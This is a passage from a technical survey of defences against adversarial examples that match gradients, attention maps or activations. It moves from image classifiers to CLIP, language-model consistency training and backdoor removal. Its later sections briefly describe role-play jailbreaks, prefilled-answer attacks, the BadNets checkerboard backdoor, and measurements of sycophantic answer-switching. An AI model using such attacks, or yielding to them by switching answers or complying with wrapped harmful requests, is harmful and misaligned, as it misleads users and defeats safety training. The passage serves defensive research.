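$$\lambda_1L_S(x)+\lambda_2D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(x),T(x)\big)+\lambda_3\big\|\nabla_xL_S(x)-\nabla_xL_T(x)\big\|_2$$

where $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the two networks' cross-entropy losses for the correct label. The last term is Zagoruyko and Komodakis's gradient-based transfer, now with robustness as the goal. The method, KDIGA, needs no attack during training, but it does have to differentiate twice.

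The argument for matching input gradients assumes that each network is close to linear within the perturbation budget, so its output at $x+\delta$ is approximately its output at $x$ plus the gradient times $\delta$. Two networks with the same output and gradients at $x$ then agree on every perturbed version of $x$, so a student that matches a robust teacher in both respects is robust too. A student that matches only the teacher's outputs can have a much larger gradient, so it can agree with the teacher on the clean image while its output changes much more under a small perturbation.

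Shao and colleagues state this as a proposition, but their proof has a gap. The gradient of the loss is a sum of how fast each wrong class's score rises relative to the correct class's, weighted by the wrong class's probability. The argument works with two classes, because the sum has only one term, but with more classes the terms can cancel. Suppose the correct class is "cat", and "dog" and "fox" each have a probability of 0.1. In some direction, the student's dog score rises relative to its cat score exactly as fast as its fox score falls relative to it, while none of the teacher's scores change. Both networks then have a loss gradient of zero in that direction, yet an attacker can follow it to change the student's prediction from cat to dog. The proof also assumes that the student's total loss is exactly zero. This would require a probability of 1 for the correct class, which makes the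 loss gradient zero however the logits change with the input, so matching it achieves nothing.

Their second result avoids these assumptions. For any perturbation within the budget,

$$\big|L_S(x+\delta)-L_T(x+\delta)\big|\le\gamma_S+\gamma_T+L_S(x)+L_T(x)+\varepsilon\big\|\nabla_xL_S(x)-\nabla_xL_T(x)\big\|$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest error that the linear approximation of a network's loss makes within the budget. Matching gradients shrinks the last term, but the bound is only useful if both networks are also nearly linear. At 8/255, Shao and colleagues measured a $\gamma_S$ of 10.3 for a student of ordinary distillation and 4.9 for one with gradient matching. A network can already be wrong once its loss exceeds 0.69, where the correct class's probability drops below one half. The bound is therefore far too loose to guarantee anything at this budget, though it does suggest why the second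 student is more robust.

The CIFAR-10 students were MobileNetV2 networks, and their teacher was a wide residual network trained with TRADES. The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD-20. "Robust distillation" is Goldblum and colleagues' method, which gives the student perturbed images.

| Network | Clean | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.92 | 72.28 | 56.68 |
| Ordinary distillation | 92.56 | 12.55 | 5.97 |
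| Gradient matching | 93.03 | 30.16 | 17.81 |
| Robust distillation | 91.65 | 49.49 | 20.73 |
| Robust distillation and gradient matching on clean images | 92.22 | 53.46 | 25.85 |
| Robust distillation and gradient matching on perturbed images | 90.67 | 52.58 | 27.50 |

Ordinary distillation lost nearly all of the teacher's robustness. Gradient matching recovered some of it without lowering clean accuracy, and it helped when added to robust distillation. Gradient matching alone was roughly as good as robust distillation at 8/255 but 19 points behind at 4/255, although Shao and colleagues call the two comparable. All the students were far less robust than their teacher, partly because half the weight in the loss went to classifying clean images. Shao and colleagues mention that robust distillation does better without that term.

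Their AutoAttack results cover only ImageNet, with budgets of up to 0.01, less than a third of 8/255. At 0.01, a ResNet-18 student kept 3.9% accuracy, while its robust teacher kept 30.0%.

### Matching gradients without computing them

*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023) found that matching gradients directly barely helps a student that already trains on perturbed images. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 student trained with Goldblum and colleagues' robust distillation had 24.77% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a direct gradient penalty added, accuracy was between 24.6% and 25.3%, whatever the penalty's weight. Small weights hardly brought the gradients closer, and large ones made training converge poorly.

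Their alternative, IGDM, compares how much each network's output changes between two opposite perturbations:

$$D\big(f_S(x+\delta)-f_S(x-\delta),\;f_T(x+\delta)-f_T(x-\delta)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation that the training attack found. If a network is nearly linear around $x$, the difference between its two outputs is about $2\,\nabla f(x)^\top\delta$, so the loss compares the teacher's and student's gradients along $\delta$ without computing them. For example, if the teacher's cat logit falls from 4 to 3 between $x-\delta$ and $x+\delta$ and the student's falls from 5 to 1, the loss penalises the student's steeper fall. A student whose logit fell from 9 to 8 would incur no penalty, because the loss compares only the changes in the logits and not their values, so the method also needs an ordinary output loss.

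This loss covers the change in each class's logit separately, which fixes the problem shown in the dog and fox example. But it covers only one direction per image at each step, so Lee and colleagues rely on the attack to find new directions as the student changes.

They added the loss to several distillation methods. RSLAD matches the student's outputs on clean and perturbed images to the teacher's output on the clean image. AdaAD gives the student and teacher the same perturbed image and also uses the teacher to generate the attack. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 students under AutoAttack. The teachers' accuracy was 38.83% on CIFAR-100 and 56.94% on CIFAR-10.

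| Method | CIFAR-100 | With IGDM | CIFAR-10 | With IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust distillation | 24.77 | 28.79 | 49.49 | 50.20 |
| RSLAD | 26.76 | 29.78 | 52.13 | 53.10 |
| AdaAD | 28.06 | 30.32 | 52.79 | 54.02 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed in most cases. These gains are better evidence for adding map matching to logit pairing than anything in the previous sections, because Lee and colleagues kept the rest of each method fixed and tested with AutoAttack. However, they tuned the weight of their own loss and left the other methods' settings as published, which probably favours IGDM a little.

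Some of the gain may also come from showing the teacher perturbed images, which robust distillation and RSLAD don't do. AdaAD already does, and it gained less than the other two on CIFAR-100. It still gained 2.26 points, so this can't explain all of the gain.

Training time depends on how the attack works. AdaAD took 10.6 minutes for one pass through CIFAR-100, and adding IGDM raised this to 11.2. Most of that time is spent running the large teacher at every attack step. When Lee and colleagues attacked the student alone, AdaAD took 2.3 minutes, but its accuracy fell to 25.62%. Adding IGDM to this faster version raised the time to 3.4 minutes and the accuracy to 29.34%, which is higher than the original AdaAD's accuracy and took about a third of the time.

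One test of whether robust networks are close to linear added random noise of up to 8/255 and divided the error of the linear approximation by the size of the network's output. For three robust teachers, the error was 1.2% to 1.6% of the output. This supports near-linearity less than it seems to, because random noise changes a robust network's output very little, so the error would be a small share of the output even if the change were far from linear. A harder test would use adversarial perturbations instead of noise and divide the error by the size of the change in the output.

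### Class activation maps from a robust teacher

Yin, Xiao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Distillation Based on Slack Matching and Attribution Region Alignment*, kept the idea of matching maps but chose CAMs, which weight each channel by its effect on a class. Their loss is the mean squared difference between the teacher's and the student's maps:

$$L_{\text{align}}(x)=\frac1{HW}\sum_{u,v}\big(M^T(u,v)-M^S(u,v)\big)^2$$

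The loss itself takes little compute, but the teacher has to process every perturbed image. The training attack is also designed to increase the difference between the maps, unlike the attacks in most earlier defences.

The formula can also include a loss for clean images, but the published setting gives that term a weight of zero. The teacher and student therefore both receive the perturbed image, and the loss doesn't compare a clean map with a perturbed one. The student learns to respond to an attack as the teacher does.

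The maps aren't normalised, so if the clean and perturbed maps matched perfectly, both inputs would have the same logit for every class the maps cover. The formula doesn't specify which classes those are.

Their second change relaxes the output loss. Instead of the KL divergence, they use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the classes:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

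Here $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks that the two networks give class $i$, and $n$ is the number of classes. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the correlation is 1. Yin and colleagues argue that a small student can't match a large teacher's exact probabilities, and that training it to do so makes it less robust.

But rank correlation treats all ranks alike. With ten classes, swapping the top two lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 0.988, the same as swapping the bottom two, although only the first swap changes the predicted label. Ranks also have no useful gradient, so the method replaces them with steep sigmoid functions. With the published steepness of 1,000, the gradient practically disappears once two classes' probabilities differ by more than about 0.02. The basic version of the method also has no loss on the correct label, so the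 student may learn much of which class to predict from the CAM loss, apart from any effect that loss has on which image regions it uses.

In an ablation to separate the two changes, Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with the KL divergence alone, the KL divergence and map alignment, the rank loss alone, and both new losses together. The students trained with both new losses were the most robust under PGD, CW and AutoAttack, and they conclude that both losses matter. They published the results only as a bar chart without exact values.

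AdaAD gives a rough idea of the size of the combined effect, because it uses the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs on the same perturbed image. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Student and data | Teacher | AdaAD | Both new losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10, 59.87 | 51.41 | 52.66 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10, 55.34 | 51.99 | 52.36 |
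| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10, 59.87 | 49.53 | 52.17 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10, 35.06 | 27.18 | 29.16 |

Together, the two losses add 0.4 to 2.6 points, similar to what IGDM adds to AdaAD. An extended version, which relies less on the teacher's predictions when they are uncertain, reached 53.40% in the first comparison.

### Controlling channels

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) studied the activity of individual channels, which an attention map leaves out. They averaged each of the 512 channels in the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 over all positions and compared clean and perturbed images. In an ordinary network, attacks made the channels respond more strongly overall and spread the activity more evenly by activating channels that clean images of the same class rarely use. Adversarial training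 largely fixed the stronger response, but perturbed images still activated around 150 of the rarely used channels. An attention map could entirely miss this change in which channels are active, because it adds the channels together.

Their defence, CAS, adds a small linear classifier to a chosen layer. It predicts the class from the channel averages, and its weights for a class serve as a measure of how important each channel is to that class. The network multiplies each channel by its weight before passing the activations on. Training adds the small classifier's own cross-entropy loss on perturbed images to the usual loss:

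$$L(\theta,x',y)+\frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}L_{\text{CAS}}^{(s)}(x',y)$$

where $S$ is the number of layers with such a classifier. There is no matching involved, since the loss never compares a clean image with its perturbed version. The extra layers are cheap, but unlike a map penalty they remain in the finished network.

During training, the network uses the weights for the correct class. In use, the correct class isn't available, so the network uses the weights for the class that the small classifier predicts, and an attacker can influence that prediction. Suppose the channel weights are (1, 0.1) for "cat" and (0.1, 1) for "dog", and an attack changes a cat's channel averages from (3, 1) to (1, 3). The cat weights would turn these into (1, 0.3), making the cat channel the stronger one again. But the small classifier now scores "cat" at 1.3 and "dog" at 3.1, so the network applies the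 dog weights, which give (0.1, 3) and make the error worse.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, criticised CAS on other grounds. They argued that Bai and colleagues had not shown that the channels CAS suppresses are responsible for errors, so there is no guarantee that it improves robustness. CAS combined with MART reached 48.45% under AutoAttack, but MART is itself a defence, so this result doesn't show that CAS improves robustness.

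CIFS measures a channel's relevance by how much it raises the combined score of the few most likely classes, then suppresses channels with negative relevance. It includes several classes in case the top prediction is wrong. In the cat and dog example, both channels would have a relevance of 1.1, so CIFS would suppress neither. This wouldn't correct the error or amplify it as CAS does. A small separate network supplies the scores, which avoids the higher derivatives the full network would require.

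Yan and colleagues also found a link between channels and robustness within a single adversarially trained network. It classified 69.0% of automobiles correctly under PGD-20 but only 16.7% of cats. The channels that responded most to automobiles were usually those with the largest weights for that class, but this wasn't true for cats. This is a correlation across classes, and the network may do worse on cats because they are harder to tell apart from other animals.

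CIFS raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 under PGD-100 by four points. One of its settings uses a steep sigmoid that acts almost like an on/off switch for each channel, so its gradient is mostly close to zero. This could mask gradients from PGD, so this kind of defence particularly needs testing with gradient-free attacks. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) goes further than either method by scaling individual activations instead of whole channels, so the scaling can also vary by position.

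### Should hidden layers stay still?

Every matching loss assumes that hidden layers should respond to a perturbed image as they do to the clean one. This is questionable because Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, report that a robust network already perceives the adversarial examples that fool it more consistently than those that don't. One explanation is that the images that fool it lie so close to a decision boundary that a tiny change is enough to alter the prediction. A penalty on changes in the maps would then be smallest on the images where the defence is most needed.

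Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, argue that a network should keep its label under attack but let its internal response change with the perturbation. They define the ideal as

$$h_j(x+\mu\delta)-h_j(x)=\mu\big(h_j(x+\delta)-h_j(x)\big)$$

for every layer $j$ and every $\mu$ between 0 and 1, where $h_j$ is the layer's activation. Half of the perturbation should produce half of the change. They present this as the opposite of consistent perception, but the equation only asks for the change to be proportional. A network whose layers don't respond to the perturbation at all satisfies it too, because both sides are zero.

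Their motivation is an experiment on images that an attack can push over the boundary with a tenth of the usual budget. Changing the perturbation strength for these images during training barely affected robustness, while weak perturbations improved clean accuracy. For all other images, full-strength perturbations were essential. Their method therefore trains with weaker attacks on images near the boundary.

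It also adds a loss on the outputs. From two random augmentations of an image, $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$ (crops or mirror images, for example), an attack produces the perturbed versions $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$. The loss then compares the prediction for a blend of these with a blend of the clean predictions:

$$\ell\Big(f\big(\lambda\dot x'+(1-\lambda)\ddot x'\big),\;\lambda f(\dot x)+(1-\lambda)f(\ddot x)\Big)$$

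This loss aligns predictions along the line between two images. Despite the definition, it has no term for the hidden layers, so any effect on them is indirect.

One of the paper's two theorems concerns a simple model in which each of two classes is a cloud of normally distributed points in $d$ dimensions. In this model, the gap between ordinary and robust error grows in proportion to $\sqrt d/\log d$, and a number of unlabelled examples proportional to $\sqrt d$ can close it. The theorem supports consistency losses in general, but it assumes independent new examples, whereas the method uses augmented copies of the training images.

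For the other theorem, Wang, Ye and colleagues expand the loss into a series of derivatives and conclude that it regularises derivatives of every order. The $k$-th derivative has the coefficient

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)-(1-\lambda)^k}{k!}$$

which is zero for $k=1$, so the series starts with the second derivative. The loss penalises curvature and leaves the gradient alone. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier has no curvature at all, and it was still easy to attack. Gradient matching and this loss could therefore complement each other, one controlling the slope and the other keeping the slope valid further from the image. The theorem also assumes a smooth network and a perturbation budget that shrinks to zero, neither of which holds for a network with ReLUs at 8/255.

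The gains are small. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. An earlier consistency method reached 83.42% and 47.72%, and the difference in robust accuracy is smaller than the spread between runs. Adding the method to ReBAT, a stronger defence, raised robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65% and clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76%.

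### Clean and robust teachers

These methods differ in what they require from a teacher. A teacher trained only on clean images is accurate on them, so its logits, attention maps and activations for those images are good targets. When an image is perturbed, the teacher's attention map changes and its label is often wrong. Cui and colleagues, Suzuki and colleagues, and the map-matching defences with a frozen teacher show the teacher only clean images. Yin and colleagues' loss would make little sense with a teacher trained only on clean images.

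A robust teacher is usually less accurate on clean images, but its responses to perturbed ones are still worth copying. Lee and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation kept growing during ordinary training but stayed small during adversarial training. A robust teacher's gradients are therefore also more useful, because they stay accurate over more of the perturbation budget than a clean teacher's, which describe only the immediate surroundings of an image.

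Shao and colleagues' ImageNet results fit this. They used gradient matching with two teachers, a vision transformer (ViT-S/16) trained on clean images and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Both students were ResNet-18s. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 images under AutoAttack at four budgets.

| Network | Clean | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 68.7 | 14.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
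| Clean teacher | 77.6 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Student of the clean teacher | 60.0 | 47.2 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| Robust teacher | 63.1 | 47.5 | 42.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| Student of the robust teacher | 54.2 | 45.9 | 31.9 | 19.1 | 3.9 |

At the smallest budget, the two students did about equally well. At larger budgets, the robust teacher's student did better, though it was less accurate on clean images. The teachers have different architectures, which could explain some of the difference between the students.

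At 0.003, the clean teacher's student was much more robust than the teacher, so it can't have got all of its robustness from the teacher. The penalty may have worked mainly by keeping the student's gradients small. On clean images, Zagoruyko and Komodakis got most of the benefit of gradient transfer by penalising large gradients without any teacher, and the same control would be useful here.

A student can also start with good clean accuracy. When Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-S/16 to match the robust ResNet-50, the ViT kept its clean accuracy of 77.7%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.003 rose from 6.0% to 32.6%. At 0.01, its accuracy was still only 1.1%.

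A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, AdaAD's ResNet-18 student was slightly less robust with the stronger of the two CIFAR-10 teachers, while the student trained with map alignment and the rank loss was slightly more robust. Both differences were well under one point.

MTARD, one of the methods that Yin and colleagues retrained, uses both kinds of teacher. It matches the student's outputs to a clean teacher's on clean images and to a robust teacher's on perturbed ones. With the stronger robust teacher, its ResNet-18 student had 86.84% clean accuracy, compared with 85.26% for AdaAD, but only 46.12% under AutoAttack, slightly below plain adversarial training. The two teachers can give quite different probabilities for nearly the same picture, so a student that copies both has to change its output within the perturbation budget,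 which the other losses try to prevent.

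## Does the method carry over to transformers, language models and backdoors?

The map-matching defences so far protect convolutional networks, whose attention maps only summarise what a layer has already computed. A transformer uses its attention weights in the computation itself, so matching attention there is a different operation. Defenders also use the attention-transfer loss to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a network during training.

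### Attention inside a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as patches of an image or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. From each vector, a self-attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. With these as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ for the length of a key, the layer computes

$$P=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\Big),\qquad \text{output}=PV$$

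The softmax acts on each row separately. The entry $P_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and the weights in a row add up to 1. Most layers have several heads, each with its own weights.

A convolutional attention map has one number per position, whereas self-attention has one per pair of tokens. Matching these weights constrains the computation itself, but it doesn't constrain the values they multiply. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two patches whose values are 4 and 0, so the output is 3. If a perturbation swaps the two values, the output falls to 1, although the weights haven't changed.

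Copying another transformer's attention can lower accuracy even on clean images. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* tested 20 pretrained teachers from 11 families. With teachers from seven families, students that copied the teacher's attention or learned to imitate it were more accurate than students without a teacher, by up to 13.9 percentage points. With teachers from other families, they were less accurate, by up to 5.1 points.

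### A compact transformer for radio signals

Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) matched self-attention weights to make a small transformer more robust in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*. The transformer classifies radio signals by which of 11 modulation schemes they use to carry data. A sender who wants to avoid eavesdropping can add a perturbation that makes the transformer misclassify the scheme.

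The teacher has four layers and 801,675 parameters, and it learned through adversarial training. The student has two layers and 230,699 parameters. With $P^k$ for the weights in layer $k$, summed over heads, the student minimises

$$L(\theta,x',y)+\sum_{k=1}^{3}\big\|P_T^{k}(x')-P_S^{1}(x')\big\|_2+\sum_{k=2}^{4}\big\|P_T^{k}(x')-P_S^{2}(x')\big\|_2$$

Both networks receive the perturbed signal $x'$, as in Yin and colleagues' defence. Each of the student's layers has three different targets, so it can only compromise between them.

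The budget limits the total power of the perturbation. At the largest budget, the perturbation has a tenth of the power of the background noise and a hundredth of the power of the signal. Under PGD at this budget, the teacher's accuracy was 63.1% and the student's was about 63%, so the student was roughly as robust as a teacher more than three times its size. A compact transformer with ordinary adversarial training reached 50.8%. Under a one-step gradient attack, the student reached 71.7%, about 14 points more than adversarial training. On a second dataset with simulated fading, the student's lead over adversarial training under PGD was 19.0 points for one type of radio channel and 9.6 for another.

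Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues give no result for the same training without the attention term, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Their adversarial training baseline gives clean signals half the weight in training, whereas the student trains only on perturbed ones, which could raise robust accuracy by itself. A distillation method that also trains only on perturbed signals is a fairer comparison. It was about ten points less accurate under PGD, but a quarter of its loss trains the student to match a teacher that isn't robust.

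They attribute the improvement to smoothness. The average length of the loss gradient was 0.015 for their student, 0.039 for adversarial training and 0.066 for ordinary training. Small gradients can also be a sign of gradient masking. PGD examples built on a different transformer left 80.0% accuracy, so they were weaker than the white-box attack, as expected without masking. But they report no results for AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack. The published PGD algorithm also has no step limit. They must have used one in practice, because otherwise the attack would never have stopped on signals it couldn't break.

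### Text-guided maps in CLIP

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that were trained on 400 million captioned images to give each image and its caption similar vectors. It classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of phrases that name the possible classes. It can therefore classify images from datasets it wasn't trained on, which is called zero-shot classification.

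Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, added map matching to the adversarial training of CLIP's image network, which is a transformer. They compute the maps from image patch features rather than self-attention weights. They multiply each patch's feature vector by the text vector of the correct class, then arrange the results in a grid and normalise it. The result resembles a CAM, with the text vector in place of the classifier's weights.

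With $G_T$ for the maps of the original CLIP, which stays frozen, and $G_S$ for those of the network in training, the loss is

$$L(\theta,x',y)+\alpha\big\|G_S(x')-G_T(x)\big\|_2+\beta\big\|G_S(x)-G_T(x)\big\|_2$$

The $\alpha$ term pulls the map of the perturbed image towards the original map, and the $\beta$ term keeps the clean map from drifting. Li, Feng and colleagues' loss has the same two parts. The guarantee for CAMs doesn't apply here, because the loss normalises the maps and covers only the correct class.

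Yu and colleagues trained on Tiny-ImageNet with two steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual size for CIFAR-10. They tested on Tiny-ImageNet and 15 other datasets, including pets, food, satellite images and medical scans. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. FARE and PMG-AFT are earlier defences that keep the network's features or outputs close to those of the original CLIP.

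| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.42 | 4.90 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial training | 43.36 | 28.83 | 28.28 |
| FARE | 59.85 | 18.25 | 19.78 |
| PMG-AFT | 46.60 | 32.51 | 30.78 |
| Text-guided maps | 56.44 | 42.09 | 30.86 |

The lead over PMG-AFT is 9.58 points under PGD but only 0.08 under AutoAttack, where Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is limited. The last row mixes two versions of the defence, because they lowered $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.009 for the AutoAttack experiments. The version with 56.44% clean accuracy has no published AutoAttack result.

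The PGD attack was weaker than you would expect from 100 steps, because each step was as large as the whole budget and a pixel could only jump between its original value and the two extremes. The advantage of text-guided maps over PMG-AFT also seems to disappear at larger budgets. Averaged over 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, accuracy was 20.45% with text-guided maps and 19.27% with PMG-AFT. If the results in the table are for 1/255, PMG-AFT was more robust at the two larger budgets, with an average accuracy of about 12.7% against 9.6% for text-guided maps.

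An ablation under PGD-100 shows which part of the loss helped:

| Loss | Clean | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 44.97 | 29.45 |
| With the $\alpha$ term | 49.96 | 31.71 |
| With both map terms | 56.48 | 41.96 |

Matching the perturbed image's map to the clean one added only 2.26 points of robust accuracy. Keeping the clean maps close to the original CLIP's added 10.25 points, although that loss term doesn't use perturbed images. Yu and colleagues didn't test it alone, so it might have worked nearly as well without the first term. When they replaced the text-guided maps with Grad-CAM maps, robust accuracy was 29.47%, almost the same as with no map loss.

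A later comparison is less favourable to text-guided maps. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists an average robust accuracy of 29.28% for them and 29.34% for FARE, which had trailed by 11 points in Yu and colleagues' AutoAttack results. The ranking of these defences evidently depends a lot on how researchers train and attack them.

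### Plain and misleading prompts

In a language model, the perturbation can be added text. A model may answer a factual question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the user expresses a preference for it, which is called sycophancy. It may also refuse a dangerous request but comply when the same request is part of a role-play, which is one kind of jailbreak.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to treat a misleadingly wrapped prompt like the plain one, and compared two ways of doing it. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches outputs. The model first answers the plain prompt, then learns to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the residual stream, which is the vector for each token that successive layers add to:

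$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{t,l}(\text{wrapped})-h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{plain})\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{t,l}$ is the vector at token $t$ after layer $l$, and $h^0$ comes from the model before this training. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because matching at every position made training unstable. ACT matches activations, not attention maps or self-attention weights. The most similar image defence is ARREST, which matches full activation tensors to those of a frozen copy.

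Before training any models this way, Irpan and colleagues checked whether consistent activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on wrapped prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the plain prompts. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting the activations in only one layer raised the rate to 65%. This is more direct than any evidence that attacks on images succeed by moving the attention map, because the experiment changed the activations without changing the input.

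The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy and how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests. All figures are in per cent.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided: before | ACT | BCT | Jailbreak success: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
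| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

BCT and ACT did about equally well on sycophancy, but BCT, which matches outputs, stopped far more jailbreaks. It also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. Gemini answered 75.5% of harmless prompts that look dangerous after BCT and 88.3% after ACT.

Irpan and colleagues also combined the BCT and activation losses on Gemini, which is the nearest equivalent here to adding map matching to logit pairing. Averaged over two test sets, jailbreaks succeeded 6.6% of the time with both losses and 5.7% with BCT alone, so matching activations did not reduce jailbreaks further. They suspect that the activation loss had too small a weight to influence training. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the distance between the activations for plain and wrapped prompts grew, so a model can learn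 to answer consistently without its activations becoming more similar.

### Matching attention weights in language models

A follow-up does match self-attention. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, penalise differences between the attention weights for the plain and wrapped prompts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q)=\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,m\big)+\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,m\big),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

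Here $p$ and $q$ are the rows of attention weights for the same token in the two prompts. Unlike the KL divergence, this measure stays finite when one row gives zero weight to a token and the other gives it positive weight. The loss averages the measure over layers, heads and shared tokens.

They measured sycophancy as the increase in how often a model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. Averaged over five models, attention matching cut this increase to 1.9% of its original size on held-out prompts, compared with 4% for ACT and 78% for BCT. BCT, the output-matching baseline, could probably have done better here, since it performed as well as ACT in Irpan and colleagues' experiments. On a separate sycophancy test, attention matching lowered the rate only from 90% to 84%. Much of what the models learned may therefore be specific to the kind of prompt used in training.

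The effect on jailbreaks varied by model. The table shows the percentage of ClearHarm jailbreaks that succeeded.

| Model | Before | Attention matching | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51 | 23 | 61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49 | 24 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 31 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6 | 27 | 8 |

Qwen3 4B refused almost everything at first, and attention matching made it much less safe. Its frequent refusals left only 65 prompts suitable for its training, compared with 137 to 175 for the other models. Overfitting to so few prompts may have caused the loss of safety, though BCT used the same prompts and did little damage.

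Attention matching can't work against prefilled answers, where the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is". In these models, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The prompt comes before the prefilled words, so its attention weights are the same with or without them. The loss is therefore zero from the start, even though the attack changes the answer. BCT acts on the words that follow and eliminated the measured effect of these attacks.

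Gautam and colleagues also tested the language-model version of the premise behind map matching, that jailbreaks succeed by drawing attention away from the request. In three models, harmful wrappers shifted attention from the request to the wrapper, but the shift was about the same whether the model complied or refused. Completely switching off selected attention heads reduced compliance, while biasing where those heads attended had weak and inconsistent effects. The heads therefore affect compliance, but a simple measure of where attention goes doesn't capture how.

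The choice between internal signals may matter less than it seems. Training on any one of the attention weights, the residual stream or the activations between them also lowered the losses for the other two. All three shifted the model's activations in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different direction. None of the internal targets helped when the problem built up over a whole conversation. After 20 turns in which a user rejected every answer, models trained on internal targets showed more signs of distress than the untrained model, while BCT nearly eliminated them.

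### Removing backdoors

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a backdoor. In the BadNets attack, the attacker stamps a 3 × 3 checkerboard on the corner of some training images and labels them all as one target class. A network trained on this data classifies ordinary images normally but assigns images with the checkerboard to the target class.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, use attention transfer to remove the backdoor. The defender needs a small set of clean images, normally 5% of the training data, and proceeds in two steps:

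1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on the clean images. This copy becomes the teacher.
2. Train the original backdoored network, now the student, on the same images with the classification loss and Zagoruyko and Komodakis's normalised map loss.

The maps are squared sums of the channels after each of the network's three groups of layers. The defence uses no perturbed images and no images containing the trigger, so the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

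The table shows the attack success rate, which is the percentage of images containing the trigger that the network assigns to the target class. The reflection attack uses a traffic-sign dataset, and the others use CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor | Before | Fine-tuning only | Neural Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 17.18 | 4.77 |
| Trojan | 100 | 71.76 | 19.63 |
| Blended noise | 99.97 | 36.60 | 4.04 |
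| Clean-label | 99.21 | 75.08 | 9.18 |
| Sinusoidal pattern | 99.91 | 9.18 | 2.52 |
| Reflection | 95.16 | 14.38 | 3.18 |
| Average | 99.04 | 37.36 | 7.22 |

Average clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%, about the same as with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a good control because it uses the same clean images without the map loss, and the difference is large for most attacks. Li, Lyu and colleagues chose the weight of the map loss separately for each attack, but they suggest raising it until clean accuracy becomes unacceptable, which a defender can do without knowing the trigger. With only 1% of the training data, the average success rate was still 35.93%.

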